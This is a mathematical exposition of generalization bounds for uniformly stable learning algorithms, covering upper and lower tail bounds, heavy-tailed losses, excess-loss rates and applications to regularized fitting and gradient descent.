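**One block.** Take a block $B$ at level $l$ and add the differences for its $2^l$ members. In the case $n = 8$ with $B = \{3,4\}$, the difference for example 3 no longer involves $z_4$. It depends on $z_3$ and on the examples outside $B$. In the same way, the difference for example 4 depends on $z_4$ and on the examples outside $B$. If we fix everything outside the block, the differences are therefore independent of each other, and each has mean 0 because $g_i$ averages to 0 over $z_i$. The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality applies, and averaging over the outside examples afterwards does not change the bound:

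$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in B}\big(g_{i,l} - g_{i,l+1}\big)\Big\|_p \le 3\sqrt{2p\,2^l}\cdot 4\gamma\sqrt{p\,2^l} = 12\sqrt{2}\,p\gamma\,2^l.$$

This step uses the weak dependence between the error terms. Applying the triangle inequality inside the block would give $2^l$ times the norm of one difference, which is too large by a factor of order $\sqrt{2^l/p}$ on big blocks.

Level $l$ has $n/2^l$ blocks. By the triangle inequality, the sum over all of them has norm at most $12\sqrt{2}\,p\gamma n$. The block size cancels, so this bound is the same at every level.

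The triangle inequality bounds the total by the sum of the contributions from all $\log_2 n$ levels. This is the only step where the logarithm of the sample size enters.

Dividing by $n$, and adding $2\gamma$ for the difference between $\Delta$ and the average of the $g_i$, we arrive at

$$\|\Delta\|_p \le 12\sqrt{2}\,p\gamma\log_2 n + 4L\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + 2\gamma.$$

If $n$ is not a power of two, we can pad the list of functions with zeros. That at most doubles its length, so the constant 12 becomes 24 and $\log_2 n$ is rounded up. Finally, Markov's inequality for the $p$-th power, with $p = \ln(1/\delta)$, limits $|\Delta|$ by $e\|\Delta\|_p$ except with probability $\delta$. Up to a constant, the tail is therefore

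$$|\Delta| \lesssim L\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \gamma\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\,\log n.$$

The proof also shows why the two terms have tails of different shapes. The sampling error has one factor of $\sqrt{p}$. The stability term has two, one from the fluctuation of a single difference and one from summing a block, and their product gives the factor $\log(1/\delta)$.

The 2018 tail bound now follows, up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Since $|\Delta|$ never exceeds $L$, we may replace the stability term by $L$ whenever $L$ is smaller. The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the resulting term is at most of order $\sqrt{\gamma L\log n\,\log(1/\delta)}$.

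### Removing the last logarithm

The second-moment bound has no factor of $\log n$, so Bousquet and colleagues suspected that the one in their tail bound was avoidable and asked whether it could be removed. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a proof that bounds the whole sum in one step, without using levels, for the special case in which every example is a coin flip. The proof then reduces the general case to this one.

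**Double centring.** Subtract from each $g_i$ the part that depends on $z_i$ alone:

$$h_i = g_i - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid z_i].$$

The subtracted parts are independent and again produce the sampling error. Each remaining part $h_i$ averages to 0 both over $z_i$ with the other examples fixed and over the other examples with $z_i$ fixed. Let $\beta = 2\gamma$ denote the sensitivity of $h_i$ to the other examples. The goal is to show that the norm of $\sum_i h_i$ is at most a constant times $pn\beta$.

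**An exponential moment on sign vectors.** Suppose that each example is a fair sign $\varepsilon_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Since $h_i$ averages to 0 over $\varepsilon_i$, it takes opposite values at the two signs, so $h_i = \varepsilon_i q_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other signs. By the other centring condition, $q_i$ has mean 0. Let $F = \sum_i \varepsilon_i q_i$. It is enough to bound $\mathbb{E}\,e^{t|F|}$ by a constant for some $t$ of order $1/(n\beta)$, because $\|F\|_p$ is then at most of order $p/t$, that is $pn\beta$, for all $p$ simultaneously.

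For $|x| \le 1/4$ we have $e^x \le \sqrt{1+2x}\;e^{4x^2}$. Using this for every $x = t\varepsilon_i q_i$, and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we can split the exponential into a product and a sum of squares:

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tF} \le \Big(\mathbb{E}\prod_i (1 + 2t\varepsilon_i q_i)\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{8t^2\sum_i q_i^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sum of squares is easy to control. Its square root, $\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}$, has a mean of at most $n\beta/2$, and flipping one sign changes it by at most $\beta\sqrt{n}$. By the bounded-differences inequality, it fluctuates by an amount of order $\beta\sqrt{n}\cdot\sqrt{n} = n\beta$, the same order as the bound on its mean. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ that made the 2002 bound too weak is therefore harmless here. The mean and the fluctuations are both of constant order after multiplication by $t$.

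The product is the difficult part. Write $a_i = 2tq_i$. If the $a_i$ were constants, the mean of $\prod_i(1 + \varepsilon_i a_i)$ would be exactly 1, because the signs are independent. But each $a_i$ depends on the other signs. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle this by reading the mean as a number of fixed points. Draw independent numbers $u_i$ uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and define a random map that sends a sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $+1$ if $u_i \le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The probability that the map leaves $x$ where it is equals

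$$\prod_i \frac{1 + x_i a_i(x)}{2}.$$

Summing over all $2^n$ sign vectors gives the mean number of fixed points, which equals the mean of the product we want to bound.

A random map of this kind has few fixed points. Suppose that $x$ is one, and let $y$ differ from $x$ in $s$ places. For $y$ to be a fixed point too, each of the $s$ numbers $u_i$ at those places has to fall between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$. These two values differ by at most order $s/n$, so the probability is at most $(cs/n)^s$ for a small constant $c$. There are at most $(en/s)^s$ such vectors $y$. The product of these two bounds is $(ce)^s$, which does not depend on $n$, and summing over $s$ gives a geometric series. With the constants of the proof, a fixed point has on average fewer than 1.7 others beside it, for any $n$.

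Let $N$ be the number of fixed points. We have just seen that $\mathbb{E}N(N-1) \le 1.7\,\mathbb{E}N$. Every whole number $N$ satisfies $N \le 1 + N(N-1)/2$, so taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}N \le 1 + 0.85\,\mathbb{E}N$. Solving this with the unrounded constants gives $\mathbb{E}N \le 2e + 1 \approx 6.4$.

Real examples are not signs, so to use the sign argument we draw a second training set $z_1', \dots, z_n'$ and flip a fair coin at each position to decide whether to use $z_i$ or $z_i'$. Once we fix the $n$ pairs, only the coins are random, and we can work with sign vectors again. Because $h_i$ averages to 0 over its own example, it equals the average, over the second training set, of its value with $z_i$ minus its value with $z_i'$. Half of this difference changes sign when the coin at position $i$ comes up the other way, as the sign argument requires.

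Fixing the pairs can upset the other centring condition, because the mean of $q_i$ over the coins may now be a number $b_i$ other than 0. By bounded differences, $b_i$ has a norm of order $\beta\sqrt{pn}$, and the leftover sum $\sum_i \varepsilon_i b_i$ is larger by a factor of order at most $\sqrt{pn}$. The correction is therefore again of order at most $pn\beta$, no larger than the main term.

Altogether $\sum_i h_i$ has norm at most $16pn\beta$. Putting in $\beta = 2\gamma$ and adding the remaining pieces,

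$$\|\Delta\|_p \le 33p\gamma + L\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}},$$

and with $p = \ln(1/\delta)$, for $\delta$ up to 0.13, Markov's inequality gives

$$|\Delta| \le e\left(33\gamma\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right) \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

(The published tail has $\ln(e^2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which makes it valid for every $\delta$ but slightly larger.) Up to constants, this bound implies all the earlier ones, including the second-moment bound. Dewasurendra showed that its order is the best possible.

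### What the constants do to the ranking

The table shows the value of each bound at $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 0.01$. In the columns without constants, every constant factor is set to 1 and the logarithms are natural.

| Bound | No constants, n = 10⁴ | No constants, n = 10⁸ | With constants, n = 10⁴ | With constants, n = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 tail | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2018 second moment and Chebyshev | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
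| 2018 tail | 0.24 | 0.022 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 2019 tail | 1.3 | 0.043 | 144 | 5.2 |
| 2020 tail | 0.45 | 0.0087 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 2026 tail | 0.068 | 0.00068 | 4.2 | 0.042 |

The value of 6.1 for the 2002 bound comes from the published formula, which contains $4\beta$ because Bousquet and Elisseeff measure stability by removing a training example. The version derived above, with $2\gamma + 1/n$, gives about 3.1, which is still too large to be useful. The 2002 and 2018 tail bounds limit $\Delta$ only from above, but two-sided versions would give only slightly different numbers.

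Without constants, the 2026 tail is the smallest entry in its column at both sample sizes. With constants, every tail exceeds 1 at $n = 10{,}000$, and only Chebyshev's inequality gives any information. The 2026 tail drops below 1 at about 178,000 examples. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires nearly 18 million examples with the 2026 tail and 180,000 with Chebyshev's inequality. The 2019 and 2020 tails had the best known order at the time, but they exceed 1 even with a hundred million examples.

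The ranking also depends on the failure probability. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ multiplies Chebyshev's limit by 100 but the 2026 tail's limit by only 3. At $n = 10^8$, Chebyshev's limit is then 0.42 and the 2026 tail's is 0.125. The two limits are equal at a failure probability of about one in 55,000. When $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, this crossover is the same for every $n$ because both limits shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A company that wants one guarantee for a thousand depots, with an overall failure probability of 0.01, needs $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for each depot, which is slightly below the crossover. With $10^8$ examples per depot, it gets a limit of 0.105 from the 2026 tail and 0.134 from Chebyshev's inequality.

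For very stable algorithms, the oldest bound is still the tightest. For example, the battery-use predictor has $\gamma = 2/n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the replacement form of the 2002 bound limits its error to 0.076, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.14 and the 2026 tail bound gives 0.17.

Much of the constant 33 in the 2026 bound comes from steps chosen for convenience. The second copy of the data contributes a factor of 2, the passage from $\gamma$ to $\beta$ contributes another, and several steps round up because the aim was to settle the order. The order describes how a bound grows as $n$ or $1/\delta$ becomes large, and it is a poor guide to which bound is smallest at a given $n$ and $\delta$. All these bounds depend only on $n$, $\gamma$, $L$ and $\delta$, which are known before the data arrive, so one can compute them all in advance and use the smallest without needing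 a union bound.

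## How sharp the bounds are and what they assume

Up to a constant factor, the 2026 tail bound limits the estimation error of a uniformly stable algorithm to $\gamma\log(1/\delta) + L\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. A better proof could reduce the constant. Showing that no proof can improve the formula itself requires a lower bound, which gives an example of a data distribution and a $\gamma$-stable algorithm, with losses between 0 and $L$, whose error is that large with probability at least $\delta$. A lower bound concerns the worst case, so other stable algorithms may have much smaller errors.

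It is easy to show that the bound must include the sampling error, because even a fixed model incurs it. No one found a learning algorithm whose bound must also include the term $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ until August 2026.

### A quadratic example that is not a learning algorithm

The upper bounds come from a theorem about $n$ functions $g_i$, one per training example, whose average is close to $\Delta$. In 2020, Bousquet and colleagues showed that this theorem cannot be improved by more than a factor of $\log n$. Let the examples be fair signs $z_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $T$ be their sum. Leaving out a part that produces the sampling error, their functions are

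$$g_i = \gamma z_i \sum_{j\ne i} z_j, \qquad \text{with average} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i = \gamma\left(\frac{T^2}{n} - 1\right).$$

Each $g_i$ averages to 0 over $z_i$ and changes by at most $2\gamma$ when another sign flips, as the theorem requires. $T$ is approximately normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$, so with probability $\delta$, $T^2/n$ reaches order $\log(1/\delta)$ and the average reaches order $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$.

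But a single $g_i$ can be as large as $\gamma(n-1)$, or about 100 when $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. In a learning problem with losses between 0 and 1, no $g_i$ can exceed 1. Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked whether a learning algorithm with bounded losses could have the same tail.

### A real learner, at one probability only

Liu and Lu (2020) constructed the first learner of this kind in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Each example consists of one of $4n^2$ directions and a random sign. There are so many directions that a training set often contains no direction twice. For every direction in the training set, the algorithm shifts its prediction slightly towards the sign that occurred there. This lowers the loss on every training example by an amount of order $\gamma$, but it leaves the true loss unchanged because a fresh example from the same direction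 has the opposite sign half of the time. To add a sampling error, Liu and Lu made examples in half of the directions count double, and some training sets by chance contain noticeably fewer of these than expected.

With probability at least 3/64, about 5%, the result is

$$\Delta \ge \frac{\gamma}{4} + \frac{L}{32\sqrt{n}}.$$

This rules out any bound that shrinks faster than $\gamma + L/\sqrt{n}$. But the inequality holds at one fixed probability, so it left open whether the stability term must grow as $\delta$ decreases. A bound of order $\gamma + L\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ would have been consistent with it.

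### Why clipping the quadratic example fails

An obvious idea is to turn the quadratic example into a learner and clip its losses to the allowed range. Suppose again that the examples are fair signs with sum $T$, and that the loss at a test sign $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,T x.$$

Replacing one example changes $T$ by at most 2 and the loss by at most $\gamma$. The true loss is 1/2 and the training loss is $1/2 - \gamma T^2/(2n)$. Their difference is $\Delta = \gamma T^2/(2n)$, which has the tail we want. The losses stay between 0 and 1 only if $|T| \le 1/\gamma$.

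For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this limit is 100, only one standard deviation of $T$. $T$ is at least 300 in about one training set in 740. At $T = 300$ the error would be 0.045 without clipping, but the coefficient $\gamma T/2$ would be 1.5, three times the largest allowed value. Clipping the coefficient to 1/2 reduces the error to 0.015. A fixed model whose loss is always $1/2 - x/2$ has the same error on this training set, so the remaining error is all sampling error.

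Dewasurendra points out that this happens at every sample size. Clipping takes effect once $\log(1/\delta)$ reaches the order of $L^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, the same point at which the stability term overtakes the sampling error. Clipping removes exactly the part of the tail that the example was meant to produce.

### Many rare features

With $p = \ln(1/\delta)$, $\Delta$ in the quadratic example is the product of a coefficient of order $\gamma\sqrt{np}$ and the average training sign, which is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. Dewasurendra gets a product of the same order, $\gamma p$, from a coefficient of order $\gamma p$ and an average sign of at least 1/4. Dewasurendra's coefficient stays within the loss range as long as $\gamma p$ is at most $L$.

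The probability $q$ that $n$ fair signs average 1/4 or more is only about $e^{-0.032n}$, so Dewasurendra gives every example a huge number of independent random signs, called features. With about $8e^{-p/2}/q$ features, the probability is at least $6e^{-p/2}$ that exactly one of them averages 1/4 or more over the training set while all the others stay clearly below.

The learner has to react to this one feature without becoming unstable. It works as follows:

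1. For each feature $j$, it adds up the feature's signs over the training set to get a score.
2. It gives the feature a coefficient $a_j$, which is 0 for most scores. Over the last $p/8$ units before the critical score of about $n/4$, the coefficient rises along a ramp from 0 to $\gamma p/16$, where it stays.
3. For a test point with features $x_j$, it computes
$$H(x) = \max_j a_j x_j - \max_j (-a_j x_j)$$
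and subtracts $H(x)/4$ from its prediction.

Replacing a training example changes every score by at most 2. The ramp has slope $\gamma/2$, so every coefficient changes by at most $\gamma$. A maximum never changes by more than the largest single change, however many features there are. If the learner added up the features instead, the changes could accumulate over an enormous number of them. $H$ contains two maxima, so $H/4$ changes by at most $\gamma/2$.

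Flipping the sign of every feature of a test point flips the sign of $H$. The features of a new point are distributed symmetrically, so $H$ averages to 0 on new data and does not affect the true loss. If one feature has reached the top of its ramp and the rest have coefficient 0, then $H(x)$ is $\gamma p/16$ times that feature's sign. This sign averages at least 1/4 over the training set, so the training loss falls by an amount of order $\gamma p$.

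The learner has two more parts. The first stores signs from the training set, much as Liu and Lu's algorithm does, and adds an error of order $\gamma$. When one example changes, this part changes by at most $\gamma/2$, which brings the bound on the learner's total change to $\gamma$. The second part is an extra random sign with the fixed coefficient $L/4$, which produces the sampling error. The task is ordinary regression with absolute error, where every label is 0 and every prediction lies between $3L/32$ and $29L/32$.

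A set of features designed for one value of $p$ gives a lower bound at one failure probability. To cover all of them with a single learner, Dewasurendra uses groups of features for $p = 16, 64, 256$ and so on. The groups for smaller $p$ have coefficients at most a quarter as large, too small to cancel the effect of the active group, and the groups for larger $p$ are almost always inactive. For large enough $n$, the same algorithm and distribution then satisfy

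$$\Pr\left(\Delta \ge c'\min\left\{L,\ \gamma p + L\sqrt{p/n}\right\}\right) \ge e^{-p} \qquad \text{for every } p \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } cn,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are universal constants. This matches the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen for every failure probability down to $e^{-cn}$.

### What follows for ordinary learners

The number of features is exponential in $n$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the group for $p = 16$ alone has about $10^{55}$ features. Dewasurendra shows that polynomially many features are not enough when they are independent and have thresholds of this kind, but does not claim that every possible example needs exponentially many. The learner is a valid worst case because uniform stability does not limit the dimension, but it gives no reason to expect such errors from, say, a regression with twenty inputs.

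The result limits a common type of analysis, in which researchers prove a stability value $\gamma$ for an optimizer and then insert $\gamma$ and $L$ into a general theorem. Any theorem that uses only $\gamma$, $L$ and the sample size must also hold for Dewasurendra's learner, so its bound must contain $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$. Removing that term for a particular optimizer requires more information, such as the curvature of the loss, the algorithm's randomness or a limit on the dimension.

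The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. The upper bound's stability term is about $90\gamma p$, while the rare features are guaranteed to contribute only about $0.0015\gamma p$ to the lower bound, even when $p$ matches one of the groups. The stored signs contribute up to $\gamma/4$ whatever $p$ is, so the guaranteed contribution of the rare features exceeds theirs only for $p$ above about 170, or $\delta$ below $10^{-74}$. Dewasurendra did not try to optimize these constants. The theorem shows how the bound must grow as $\delta$ shrinks, but it does not determine how much the logarithm matters at $\delta = 0.01$.

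### Losses without an upper limit

All the bounds so far assume that losses lie between 0 and $L$. This is true for battery use, but if a depot predicted repair costs, one wrecked van could produce a squared error larger than all the others combined. Such losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value grows.

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, replace the fixed limits by random ones. Replacing a training example $z$ by $z'$ may change the loss at any point by up to $H(z, z')$, and the model's losses at two test points $z$ and $z'$ may differ by up to $G(z, z')$. Both quantities can be arbitrarily large, but their $q$-th moments must be finite for some $q \ge 2$. Then, up to constants that depend on $q$ and except with probability $\delta$,

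$$|\Delta| \lesssim \mathbb{E}H + \left(\sqrt{n}\,\|H\|_2 + \frac{\|G\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + \left(n^{1/q}\|H\|_q + n^{1/q-1}\|G\|_q\right)\delta^{-1/q},$$

where $\|H\|_q$ is the $q$-th moment norm.

The logarithmic term accounts for many small deviations that add up, as with a normal distribution, and the $\delta^{-1/q}$ term accounts for a single extreme example. The case of a fixed model, where $H = 0$, shows where the second term comes from. Each example makes up $1/n$ of the training loss, so its loss has to differ from its expected value by $ny$ to shift the training loss by $y$. By Markov's inequality for the $q$-th power, the probability of this is at most of order $\|G\|_q^q/(ny)^q$ for a given example, and at most $n$ times that for at least one of the $n$ examples. Setting the second bound equal to $\delta$ gives $y = n^{1/q-1}\|G\|_q\,\delta^{-1/q}$.

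The table compares the two parts for a fixed model with $n = 10{,}000$, setting all constants and moment norms to 1.

| Failure probability δ | Bell-curve part | Extreme example, q = 4 | Extreme example, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.043 | 0.10 | 100 |

With $q = 4$ finite moments, extreme examples contribute little to the bound at $\delta = 0.01$ but dominate it at $\delta = 10^{-8}$. With only $q = 2$, the bound is no better than Chebyshev's inequality. A union bound over 1,000 runs multiplies the term for extreme examples by $1000^{1/q}$, which is about 5.6 for $q = 4$.

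Dropping the assumption of bounded losses also brings back the factor $\sqrt{n}$ from the 2002 bound, now multiplying $\|H\|_2$. *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a talk on this work, describes the new rate as slightly weaker. That is fair if replacing an example changes the loss by order $1/n$. If the change is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the new bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, whereas the 2026 bound for bounded losses does.

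Lei and colleagues also looked for the slow tail in simulations. They fitted ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to data with heavy-tailed noise 50,000 times, and compared how often $|\Delta|$ exceeded $y$ with how often it exceeded $1.5y$. Under an exponential tail, the ratio of the first frequency to the second grows without limit as $y$ increases. For noise whose squared error has finite moments only up to order 2.2, a tail that falls like a power of $y$ would give a ratio of $1.5^{2.2}$, or about 2.4, and the measured ratio settled near that value. The slow tail therefore does occur in this case, although Lei and colleagues leave matching lower bounds for future work.

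### A separate stability value for each example

Uniform stability uses one value for all training examples, so a single influential position determines $\gamma$. Fan and Lei (2024), in *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, give each position its own value: replacing the $i$-th example changes the loss at any point by at most $\gamma_i$, for every training set. They prove that, except with probability $\delta$,

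$$|\Delta| \lesssim \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \gamma_i^2\right)^{1/2}\log n\,\log\frac{1}{\delta} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The root mean square of the values $\gamma_i$ replaces their maximum. If 100 of 10,000 positions have $\gamma_i = 0.1$ and the others have $\gamma_i = 0.001$, the maximum is 0.1 but the root mean square is about 0.01.

This situation occurs in stochastic gradient descent, which by chance uses some examples more often than others. The choice of examples does not depend on the data, so we can fix it before applying the bound. For convex losses with limited slope and curvature and a small constant step size, $\gamma_i$ is proportional to how often the algorithm uses example $i$. After 10,000 random draws from 10,000 examples, the most frequent example has usually come up six or seven times, while the root mean square of the counts is about 1.4. Fan and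 Lei found that without the limit on curvature, the maximum and the root mean square of the $\gamma_i$ are of similar size, so there is little to gain.

The root-mean-square bound still has a factor of $\log n$ because its proof adapts the nested halvings of Bousquet and colleagues. At $n = 10{,}000$ this factor is 9.2, which is larger than the gain from using the root mean square, so the 2026 bound with the maximum is smaller for this SGD example, leaving constants aside. Keeping both improvements would require a version of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's theorem for unequal sensitivities.

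Fan and Lei still require bounded losses and stability in the worst case over all training sets. Under a similar condition on gradients, they also bound the difference between the gradient of the training loss and that of the true loss. This bound is useful for nonconvex problems, where an optimizer may find only a point with a small gradient. High-confidence bounds under still weaker conditions, such as $L_2$-stability, need other methods.

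### Excess loss of order 1/n

A bound on $\Delta$ must include the sampling error, however stable the algorithm is. Excess loss is the difference between two true losses and can be much smaller than the sampling error. For the depot with uniformly distributed battery use and $n = 10{,}000$ days, the mean excess loss is $1/(12n)$, or about 0.000008, while the sampling error at $\delta = 0.01$ is 0.016.

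The usual way to bound excess loss loses this advantage. Let $h$ again be the best model in the class, with true loss $R_h$ and training loss $\hat R_h$. For an empirical risk minimizer,

$$R(S) - R_h \le \Delta + (\hat R_h - R_h).$$

Both terms on the right are typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so bounding them separately gives a bound of that order on their sum. But the terms largely cancel, because a training set with unusually difficult examples raises the training losses of both models, which makes $\Delta$ smaller and $\hat R_h - R_h$ larger.

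Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, make use of this cancellation. They assume the Bernstein condition, which in its simplest form requires that for every model $w$ in the class, with true loss $R_w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(w,z) - \ell(h,z)\big)^2 \le B\,(R_w - R_h).$$

The condition means that a model whose true loss is close to the best model's must also have nearly the same loss as the best model on most individual examples. The depot satisfies it with $B = 4$. If $m$ is the mean battery use, the loss difference between $w$ and $m$ on a day $z$ is $(w-m)(w+m-2z)$. The square of this difference is at most $4(w-m)^2$, which is four times the excess loss $(w-m)^2$.

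*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains in a few lines why such a condition speeds up learning. Let $E$ be the excess loss. The chance variation in the comparison between the two models is of order $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their loss difference. If $\sigma$ is constant, this gives $E$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the Bernstein condition limits $\sigma^2$ to $BE$, so

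$$E \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{BE}{n}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad E \lesssim \frac{B}{n}.$$

With a trained model, we cannot apply this directly because the model depends on the examples used in the comparison. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy first replace its loss at each training example by the average loss of models trained on independent data. Stability limits the resulting error to order $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$. The remaining differences from the best model's loss are independent, and their variance is at most $B$ times the mean excess loss. Bernstein's inequality, which improves on Hoeffding's when the variance is small, then gives for an empirical risk minimizer

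$$R(S) - R_h \lesssim \left(\gamma\log n + \frac{L+B}{n}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta} \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

If an algorithm only comes close to the lowest training loss, its bound also includes a term for the shortfall. The factor $\log n$ again comes from the 2020 moment inequality, and substituting Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's version removes it. For the depot at $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is then 0.0032, leaving constants aside. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average battery use limits the excess loss to 0.00026, so the general bound has the right order in $n$ but is not tight.

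This bound does not limit how far the training loss can be from the true loss. It also requires a condition on the unknown distribution, and $B$ can be large. Suppose that a label is 1 with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, and the class contains only the two constant classifiers. The worse one has an excess loss of $2\epsilon$, but on every example exactly one of the two is right, so the square of the difference between their losses is always 1. So $B$ is at least $1/(2\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, $B/n$ is again of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

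*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $\tilde{O}(1/n^2)$* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves an even faster rate, in the best case of order $\log^2(n)/n^2$, for the excess loss when the loss function is smooth, has limited slope, and has a large gradient wherever it is well above its minimum. The depot's squared error has these properties on the interval from 0 to 1, but its mean excess loss is exactly $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of battery use, so it can fall like $1/n^2$ only if the variance shrinks with $n$.

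Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also have a bound that does not need the Bernstein condition and is useful when the training loss is small. For any $\eta > 0$, except with probability $\delta$ and for some constant $c$,

$$R(S) \le (1+\eta)\hat R(S) + c\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}\right)\left(\gamma\log n + \frac{L}{n}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

It works because losses between 0 and $L$ with a small mean also have a small variance, at most $L$ times the mean. If the training loss is 0 and $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$, the true loss is at most of order $1/n$ up to logarithms, with no $1/\sqrt{n}$ term. However, a small training loss and a small $\gamma$ can be hard to achieve together. In ridge regression, for example, a stronger penalty makes the algorithm more stable but raises its training loss.

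## What the bounds say about regularized fitting and gradient descent

The trade-off between stability and fit in ridge regression also arises in gradient descent, where more training acts like a weaker penalty. We can calculate both stability and fit when the loss is convex. Suppose that a model is a vector of parameters $w$ of length at most 1, and that its loss on any example lies between 0 and 1, is convex in $w$, and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the losses of two models differ by at most the distance between their parameters. The shortfall is again the amount by which the training loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss.

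| Method | γ | Shortfall at most | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss plus penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $4/(\lambda n)$ | $\lambda/2$ | $2/n$ |
| Gradient descent, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ | $2\eta T/n$ | $2/(\eta T)$ | $4/n$ |

The product of $\gamma$ and the shortfall is $4/n$ whatever the values of $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $T$, so reducing one increases the other. Mean excess loss is at most their sum, which reaches its minimum of $4/\sqrt n$ when both equal $2/\sqrt n$. The setting that minimizes this bound therefore has $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, where the 2002 tail bound gives no information.

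For this reason, researchers could at first prove good guarantees for these methods only on average. In 2010, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues used Markov's inequality to derive a high-probability bound for regularized fitting, and wrote that they suspected its dependence on $1/\delta$ could be improved to $\log(1/\delta)$. Hardt and colleagues bounded the error of SGD only on average. Feldman and Vondrák list high-probability versions for both methods as open problems from those two papers, and they solved both problems up to logarithmic factors with their 2019 tail bound.

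### Regularized fitting

The penalty makes the objective $\lambda$-strongly convex, so the objective rises at least as fast as $\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ at distance $d$ from its minimum. Let $F$ be the penalized training loss on $S$, let $w$ be its minimizer, and let $w'$ be the minimizer after one example has changed. If $d$ is the distance between them, strong convexity gives

$$F(w') - F(w) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}d^2.$$

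The difference on the left cannot be large, because $w'$ minimizes an objective that differs from $F$ in a single example. The penalty and the $n-1$ shared examples cancel in the comparison. What remains is the change in loss at the old example and at the new one, each at most $d$ with weight $1/n$, so the difference is at most $2d/n$. Together, the two inequalities give

$$d \le \frac{4}{\lambda n},$$

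and the loss at any point changes by at most the same amount. (Using strong convexity for both training sets would halve the constant.) If the loss has slope at most $G$ instead of 1, the value becomes $4G^2/(\lambda n)$. The depot's squared error is 2-strongly convex without a penalty and has slope at most 2, so the formula gives $8/n$, four times the value of $2/n$ that we found directly.

Let $h$ again be the best model, with true loss $R_h$ and training loss $\hat R_h$. Compared with the earlier bound for an ERM, the bound on excess loss gains a term for the shortfall:

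$$R(S) - R_h \le \Delta + \big(\hat R(S) - \min_w \hat R_w\big) + \big(\hat R_h - R_h\big).$$

The middle term is the shortfall, which is at most $\lambda/2$ because every model's penalty lies between 0 and $\lambda/2$. The last term is the sampling error of one fixed model, and only $\Delta$ requires a stability bound.

With the tail bound of order $\sqrt\gamma$ from 2018, the best choice is $\lambda$ of order $n^{-1/3}$, and the excess loss is of order $n^{-1/3}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. With their 2019 bound and $\lambda = \log(n)/\sqrt n$, Feldman and Vondrák obtained

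$$R(S) - R_h \lesssim \frac{\log(n/\delta)}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

Substituting the 2026 bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removes the logarithm of $n$. Their paper contains no such application, but the substitution is direct:

$$R(S) - R_h \lesssim \frac{4}{\lambda n}\log\frac1\delta + \frac{\lambda}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first two terms balance when $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, and the excess loss is then also of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. This choice requires fixing $\delta$ before training. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$, the bound applies to the same model for every $\delta$, but it grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.

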